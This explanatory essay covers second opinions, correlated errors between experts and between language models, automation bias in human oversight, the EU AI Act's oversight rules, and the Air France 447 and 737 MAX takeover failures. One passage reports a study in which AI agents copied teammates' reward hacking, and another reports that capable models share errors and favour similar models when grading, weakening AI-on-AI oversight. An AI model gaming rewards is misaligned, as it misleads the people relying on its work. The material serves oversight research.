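These disagreement rates don't show which doctor was right. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to operate, correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18% of cases, and each will be right in half of those. A patient who always follows the second doctor will still get the wrong answer 10% of the time, the same as if she had always followed the first. Second opinions help her only if the second doctor is better or if she has a way to settle the disagreement.

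In many of the studies, the second doctor was probably better, because patients went from general practice to a specialist or from a local hospital to a large centre. But the researchers usually only compared the two opinions. *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) examined an American programme in which specialists reviewed cases at patients' request. The diagnosis or treatment changed for more than 40% of participants. The second opinion had a moderate or major effect on the diagnosis in 21% of cases and on the treatment in 31%. It remains unclear how often the specialists were right and whether patients did better as a result. Although 95% of patients were satisfied, only 61% planned to follow the advice.

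In a study by Burger and colleagues, doctors in Utrecht started or changed a treatment for 56% of patients, but the main complaint improved or disappeared in only 28%. Some of those patients would probably have recovered anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

*Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,414 people, most of them with knee, back, hip or shoulder problems. Specialists reviewed their records without meeting them and did not confirm about 65% of the original recommendations. Yet patients who followed the second opinion were no more satisfied with the result of their treatment than those who chose something else. If the second opinions were much better than the first, we would expect the patients who followed them to be more satisfied, although satisfaction is a poor measure of whether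 an operation was necessary.

All 33 studies in the review by Greenfield and colleagues were observational, and none had control patients. None assessed cost-effectiveness or unintended harm from the second opinion, such as delayed treatment. Many patients plausibly benefit, especially those who have a rare disease or have been advised to have major surgery, but nobody has measured how many.

### When two experts make the same mistakes

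So far the arithmetic has assumed that the two experts' errors are independent. If each is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two experts each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are uncorrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

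| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the first expert's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The second expert is right 90% of the time in every row, but the value of a second opinion also depends on how correlated the two experts' errors are. At a correlation of 0.5, the second expert misses more than half of the first one's mistakes. Correlation also makes agreement less reassuring. When the experts agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong 1.2% of the time if their errors are independent and 6% of the time at a correlation of 0.5.

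Experts can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Suppose that nine cases in ten are easy, and that doctors get 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones wrong. Each doctor's overall error rate is 10%. Two doctors who judge every case separately will both be wrong in 3.25% of cases, which means a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Doctors may also make the same mistakes because they learned the same outdated rule in medical school or are looking at the same blurred scan.

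Two doctors' opinions can become more correlated when the second doctor knows the first opinion. Weyerstraß and colleagues cite an experiment in which orthopaedic surgeons recommended an intervention more often if they knew that the first doctor had recommended it. In another study they cite, about two-thirds of 65 cancer specialists thought it likely that knowing the first opinion influences the second.

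### Asking another AI model

AI makes second opinions cheap. Someone who has had one language model draft a contract can have another check it for pennies, or ask the same model five times. But developers train these models in similar ways and on much of the same text, so the models are likely to share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors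 even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models grading other models' answers favour models similar to themselves. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. But the trend is a problem for checking one very capable model with another, because although such models make fewer mistakes, the second is less likely to catch those that remain.

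AI agents that work together can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

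A client can measure how much two models' errors overlap by testing both on tasks with known answers. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 of them. If they share 55, the correlation between their errors is 0.5 and the second model misses 55% of the first one's errors. A client choosing a checker could well prefer a somewhat less accurate model that makes different mistakes. A checker that is wrong 15% of the time but shares only 20 of the first model's errors would let through 20 of the 100 instead of 55, though it would raise more false alarms.

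### Which expert to believe

When the two experts disagree, the client knows that at least one of them is wrong, but she still can't judge whose advice to follow. Goldman's criteria, such as track records and conflicts of interest, may favour one expert, but often they won't. In the German programme, about 40% of the patients who answered the question had sought another medical opinion after the second.

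It helps to arrange the second opinion well before any disagreement appears. The second expert should see the scans and test results, but not the first expert's conclusion. Once the second expert has committed to an answer, the client can reveal the first expert's answer and ask what explains any difference. This order prevents the first opinion from influencing the second, but still lets the second expert correct an oversight. If the second expert says "I read the scan differently", the client also learns what a further test needs to settle.

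Sharing test results saves money but carries over any errors in them. In Utrecht, 89% of the routine blood tests repeated ones that an earlier doctor had ordered, as did 23% to 33% of the scans, endoscopies and tissue tests. Much of this repetition was probably wasteful. But a second pathologist who looks at the same slide can't discover that the surgeon took the sample from the wrong place. It is worth repeating a test if a decision depends on it alone.

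The client should also pay the second expert for the opinion alone, because separating diagnosis from treatment removes the motive to invent work. Without that separation, doctors could all still cheat even if second opinions were compulsory. Suppose, in the example at the start of this section, that a rule forced every patient with a "major" diagnosis to get a second opinion. If all the other doctors cheated, half of a doctor's visits from patients with minor problems would be second visits, and those patients would accept anything. The doctor would then earn an average of 45 by cheating and only 40 by being honest.

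According to Weyerstraß and colleagues, German rules on second opinions before certain operations follow this principle and bar the second specialist from profiting from the patient. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who commit to getting a second opinion before certain kinds of surgery. If surgeons know about such a commitment, it should deter needless operations better than a hint does.

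Disagreement is most useful as a signal to investigate further. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time could consult a third, equally accurate doctor whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If all three make independent errors, the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time. With the mixture of easy and hard cases described above, it is wrong 6.4% of the time. On the hard cases, the majority does slightly worse than a single doctor, because most doctors get those cases wrong.

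When two experts disagree, a different kind of evidence is often better than a third opinion of the same kind. Two doctors who disagree about a shadow on a scan can order a biopsy, and two programmers who disagree about a piece of code can run it. Sometimes the client can compare the advice with a published standard. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* reports that, among 584 German cancer patients, the first recommendation was complete and followed the guidelines in 54.5% of cases. A client who cannot apply a guideline herself can still ask each expert whether the advice follows it and, if not, why.

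If no test can settle the question, the client can ask which choice would be easier to reverse. The man in the Zurich experiment could wait a year and have his teeth checked again, but no dentist could put back the enamel after drilling. Waiting is much more dangerous when the client may have cancer, so she also needs to ask both experts what would happen if she waited and that turned out to be the wrong choice.

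When both experts make the same error, they agree, so nothing prompts the further tests. In the example with easy and hard cases, 3.25% of patients would get the same wrong answer twice. One patient can do little about that, but a hospital or company that uses many second opinions can also run the further tests on a random sample of the cases where the experts agreed.

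## Watching a system that is nearly always right

Patients usually seek a second opinion once, before a decision, but a pilot supervising an autopilot has to keep checking for hours, even though the autopilot will probably work perfectly. Radiologists who read scans with the help of software face a similar task, because the software is right about most scans. Psychologists have spent more than thirty years measuring how well people catch the errors in such systems. Many of the people they tested could have caught the errors by reading a gauge or looking at the image again, so they were much better placed than a lay principal.

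Automation complacency means checking a reliable machine too little, which may do no harm for years because the machine doesn't fail. Automation bias includes trusting a system's advice, or its silence, over other evidence. A pilot makes an error of omission by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift. A pilot makes an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because an automatic checklist recommends it. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and bias are separate, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat the terms as interchangeable.

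### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine caught only some of them, and the participants had to notice the rest. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

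After about 20 minutes, people using a system whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. In some cases that constant reliability was low, so predictability seems to dull attention, as high reliability does. When participants had nothing to do except watch the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

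In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999 that compared people with and without an automatic aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. Out of 100 such events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

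Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance. On the 88 events that it announced correctly, students with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses and the others gave 71.9. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.7 and 83.7. The aid's correct prompts therefore gained about 11 correct responses, and its mistakes lost about six. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally serious, but not if the errors it causes are on average more than 1.8 times as serious as those it prevents.

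These students underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that people can stop checking a system without having great faith in it.

### Why people stop looking

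Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments like these and explained both complacency and bias mainly by attention. Someone with several tasks has to neglect some to attend to others, and tends to neglect the automated one because it seems to take care of itself. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person comes to believe that neglect is safe and checks even less often. Personality, workload and the design of the system all affect how strong this tendency becomes.

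Complacency appeared in these experiments when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. That makes sense if the system works during most of the practice. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in experts and novices, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

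Automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Romeo and Conti report that the same review found people more likely to trust a system too much when its work is harder to verify. This is a problem for lay principals, who often can't verify the work at all.

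### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. People can look at only one thing at a time, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A person who glances at the gauge every 15 seconds will miss a third of these events, even if 15 seconds is the ideal interval given everything else that needs watching. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that participants looked less often.

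The same reasoning applies to someone who checks finished work. Suppose software processes 10,000 invoices and gets one in 1,000 wrong. An error that nobody catches costs the firm £2,000. Checking an invoice costs £2 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. A check is worth making if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check.

The left side is 0.001 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £1.60, so the firm loses an average of 40p per check. The table shows the total cost for all 10,000 invoices at this error rate and at twice that rate.

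| Policy | Cost of checking | Cost of uncaught errors, 1 in 1,000 | Total | Cost of uncaught errors, 1 in 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Check everything | £20,000 | £4,000 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £28,000 |

Checking nothing is cheaper as long as the software makes fewer than one error in 800 invoices. But a firm that checks nothing may not find out when the error rate doubles. Checking 500 random invoices would cost £1,000, and the firm would expect to find 0.4 errors at the old rate and 0.8 at the new one, a difference too small to notice. If the rate rose to one in 50, the same sample would turn up about eight errors. Occasional checks can therefore reveal a collapse in quality cheaply, but they will usually miss a modest decline.

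How often it is worth checking also depends on whose losses count. If the software reads scans and each uncaught error costs £100,000, a £2 check prevents £80 of expected harm. But a radiologist who is behind schedule spends her own time on that check, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed tumour. She may therefore check as often as suits her but far too rarely for the patient.

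*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* followed up the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, so they weren't ideal observers. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

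The objection weakens the case for complacency in the 1993 experiment, but it explains Skitka's results less well. If her students had sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have got better at that task, but they didn't improve significantly. The wrong instructions also directed them to the gauge or map that would have revealed the mistake. However, the students had little at stake, so they may not have thought even a glance was worth the effort.

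When someone has good reasons for not checking, a missed error still does the same damage, so the principal has control in name only. Those reasons matter when choosing a remedy, because telling people to be more careful is unlikely to work if checking isn't worth their time.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 studies. The table shows two of these, in which doctors received a diagnosis or score from a machine that was sometimes wrong. Bond and colleagues (2018) tested 30 doctors on ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists score mammograms.

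| Doctors | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs: doctors training in cardiology | 85% | 42% |
| ECGs: other doctors | 86% | 27% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 80% | 20% |

The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they overstate the harm relative to having no AI. Still, an accuracy of 20% is so low that the wrong suggestions must have misled many of the radiologists. In the ECG study, half of the single diagnoses that doctors received were wrong. Doctors at work would see far fewer mistakes, so they would have less reason to be suspicious.

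Experience helped, but it didn't prevent all errors. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, experience reduced errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common in all groups. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Another study in the review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. We would expect this, because a false alarm shows the person where to look.

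Not every study found automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants followed the algorithm mainly when its advice fitted their prejudices. They were more inclined to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than teachers with Dutch names and similar scores. Two other studies found that people mostly followed advice that confirmed what they already believed. A human check is weak in such cases because the person and the algorithm tend to make the same errors, as two experts sometimes do.

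Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice without looking at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at the evidence and trust the machine anyway. They see the weak form as negligence and the strong form as excessive deference. As an example of the strong form, they describe how US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three airmen. The crews acted on the system's classification of the aircraft even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

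The distinction matters because better instruments may help someone who hasn't looked, but not someone who has looked and defers to the machine. It can be hard to tell which happened. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), an automatic checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots using it shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Those figures alone don't show how many pilots had looked at the other instruments. Some people also look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

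People's later accounts of how they made a decision may be unreliable. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots flew simulated flights and then described how they had made their decisions. The pilots tended to "remember" seeing evidence that they expected to see but that had not been there.

### Training, responsibility and explanations

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students first received one of three kinds of training. They then did the same kind of task as before, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

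| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and that they must check the aid | 2.59 |

Skitka found that only the training about automation bias made a significant difference. Students who received it followed a third fewer wrong instructions than those told only that they could check, though they still followed 43% of them. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member had any effect, although the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch gauges.

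None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Training may work better against bad instructions because receiving an instruction can prompt a trained person to check it. When the aid gives no alert, the person has to remember to check without a prompt.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful. But in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

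Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in which people chose job applicants with the help of AI. Telling them about the AI's possible errors made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility didn't. Those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. It seems more useful to tell overseers which mistakes a system can make than to remind them that they will be held responsible.

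Explanations of the AI's advice have done badly as a remedy in experiments. In one study in the review, heatmaps showed radiologists which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies found that complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones made them even more likely to accept bad advice. Explanations often made people trust the AI more without making their decisions more accurate.

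Language models write fluently, which makes this problem worse. An explanation can help when it points to something the person overseeing the work can check, such as a page in a document, but a non-expert often can't check the rest.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see the machine's answer first tend to adopt it. Participants in a study by Agudo and colleagues (2024) were significantly more likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessment if they saw it before forming their own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs that force people to think by making them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. According to Romeo and Conti, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the designs less because they took more effort.

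Having experts judge a case before they see an AI's advice can reduce overall accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall, though wrong advice misled them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own wrong answers, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

When a machine is very accurate, even a few mistaken objections can outweigh the errors people catch. Suppose an AI reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly. A radiologist who judges each scan before seeing its answer catches 20 of its 50 errors, but wrongly overrules about 28 of its correct readings, or 3%. That leaves 942 correct diagnoses, eight fewer than if she had accepted every answer. She would improve on the AI's results only if she wrongly overruled fewer than about 2% of its correct readings.

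Like any second opinion, her disagreement is most useful as a reason for another test. About 48 scans would then need a closer look, and 20 of those would be real errors. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time for their final decision, and more on their own judgement when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. A hospital that asks radiologists to judge first but gives them no extra time may therefore get little benefit.

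### Letting people see failures

The 1993 experiment suggests that people watch more carefully if they have recently seen the system perform badly. In a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), which Romeo and Conti also review, people who saw an AI's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but underestimated what it could do. Training therefore has to include failures without making them seem more common than they are. Even then, the lesson may fade after months without a failure.

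Planting known errors in ordinary work, as in a seeded test of permission prompts, can keep reminding people that failures happen. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with software that misses a tumour on one scan in 1,000. She will encounter a real failure about once every 20 working days. If the hospital adds one altered scan a day, she will encounter about 21 failures in the same period, and her workload will rise by only 2%.

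Seeded tests also measure how often a radiologist notices an error. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The hospital should also count how often she objects to correct results, because she could catch every error by rejecting everything. A manager who knows nothing about radiology can use these figures, as long as someone with that knowledge prepared the cases.

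The planted errors must resemble the system's real ones, and the checker must not be able to recognise them as tests. The hospital must also remove them before anyone acts on them. The hospital's biggest difficulty is that it can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, so a checker who scores well may still miss a failure nobody has imagined. Seeded tests are also less certain to increase alertness than to measure it, because the participants in 1993 saw failures far more often than any hospital would stage them.

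### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some of those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The companies must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

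These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as those above, but left their content unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly bought time.

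Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Skitka's second experiment, even students who had just learned about the bias made many errors of both kinds. A little knowledge of AI may even increase overreliance. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while people with extensive knowledge relied on it most appropriately.

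Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias also falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 places this duty only on the provider, which designs the system. But the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases an overseer handles and how much time she gets, and Article 26 requires it to assign competent people to oversight. A provider could clearly warn a welfare office about automation bias, and the office could still give its staff 30 seconds per case.

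Overseers may also hesitate to override a system's recommendation in case it later proves correct. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes this fear and gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used an algorithm to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions, but they frequently followed the algorithm. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is sensible because it stops organisations from counting human sign-off as a safeguard before anyone has shown that the sign-off changes decisions.

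When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person did not help Skitka's crews, but the crew members watched the same display together and could leave the checking to each other. Separate verification should work better, provided that neither person knows the other's answer and both have time to look.

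A regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer relied too much on an AI system because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, for many decisions nobody can establish what the correct outcome would have been. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could also require organisations to run seeded tests with known answers and report how many planted errors their overseers catch and how many correct results they reject.

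## Taking over when the system fails

A radiologist who sees that software has missed a tumour can report the tumour, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the aircraft, perhaps at night and in bad weather, after hours with little to do. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people in this position are likely to do badly.

### What engineers leave for people to do

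Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, but leave operators the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the abnormal situations. The operator then has to handle emergencies without the routine work that taught her how the plant behaves.

Bainbridge argued that an experienced plant operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator changing a setting by hand moves the plant smoothly to its new level with a few small adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and then corrects too far, so the plant swings around the target. An operator who has lost her skill therefore has trouble telling whether the swings on her instruments come from the fault or from her own corrections.

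Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching doesn't last without practice. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there isn't time for that in an emergency.

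Making a system more reliable gives its operators less practice at taking over. Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands over control once in 10,000 flying hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year will face this about once in 14 years. If engineers make the autopilot five times as reliable, she will face it about once in 71 years, so most pilots would never face it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

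Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much worse operators become. Later accidents show what can happen when a takeover fails.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and flight controls still worked, and correct speeds returned to all the displays about a minute later. By then the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

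The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

| Minutes and seconds since disconnection | What was happening | What the pilots understood |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying pulls the nose up | The autopilot has gone, but they don't know why |
| 0:11 | The aircraft is climbing, and a stall warning has sounded briefly | The speed readings have failed, but neither pilot calls for the procedure that covers this |
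| About 0:30 | The aircraft passes 37,000 feet | The other pilot has noticed the climb and asks his colleague to descend |
| 0:46 | A stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds | Neither pilot mentions it; the pilot flying adds full power and pulls the nose up |
| 1:37 | The aircraft is near 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns, and the co-pilots tell him they have lost control |
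| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the ocean | Nobody has recognised the stall |

The cockpit gave the pilots poor information. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the on-screen messages listed only the consequences. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning also had a design flaw that made the right action look wrong. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the warning came back. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by raising the nose.

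Both co-pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But neither had trained to handle that problem, or to fly by hand, at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They had practised stalls only early in their careers, at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming.

The pilots noticed within seconds that something was wrong and acted at once, but they did not identify the problem, which made their quick action harmful. They also had little time. The aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally in under a minute, and the BEA thought that after about two minutes only an exceptionally purposeful crew might have recovered it.

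The BEA found similar behaviour in other crews, which suggests that the problem wasn't just two weak pilots. When earlier flights had lost their speed readings in cruise, the crews had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre meant for this failure, and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The failures did no harm because those crews hadn't strayed far from their flight path. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had treated the risk as under control partly because a procedure existed, but it was only a nominal control because crews didn't use it.

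In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a lower court's decision. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airbus is appealing, and notes that the ruling went against the public prosecutors' submissions (Airbus, 2026).

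### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France pilots knew about the system that had stopped working, but nobody had told the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 about the system that was pushing their plane's nose down. The plane crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots wouldn't need simulator training to switch. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, although it could act on the controls while pilots were flying by hand. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it.

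On flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain could correct this with switches on his control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, while the first officer looked for the right checklist and read it out. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The nose dropped further each time, and the aircraft crashed about a minute after the handover.

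Two other switches would have cut MCAS off. A different crew had used them the day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. Afterwards they reported some of the warnings to the engineers, but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches, so the next crew had to diagnose the problem without that information.

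Boeing had relied on pilots to do much better. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it immediately. Guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, allowed such assumptions. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have done, but it didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never had to identify the problem while several alarms went off at once.

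After the crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the signs of the fault and an instruction to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the preliminary findings that the NTSB used, the crew discussed the switches and turned them off. By then MCAS had left the nose so far down that the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the switches were apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

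The Lion Air pilots noticed the nose dropping and responded every time, and they had more time than the previous crew had needed. But they had never heard of the system that was pushing the nose down, so the failure was again in noticing what was wrong. The Ethiopian pilots seem to have recognised the problem and chosen the right remedy, but too late for it to be enough. Both captains had final authority over their aircraft, but how much control this gave them depended on what Boeing had chosen to tell them and how much time the fault left them to act.

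### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

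These results suggest Bainbridge was too pessimistic about physical skills but right to worry about knowledge. They also fit the Air France accident, in which the pilots' worst problem was not understanding what was happening. But 16 pilots are a small sample, and pilots who learned on less automated aircraft may keep their handling skills better than those who never flew much by hand.

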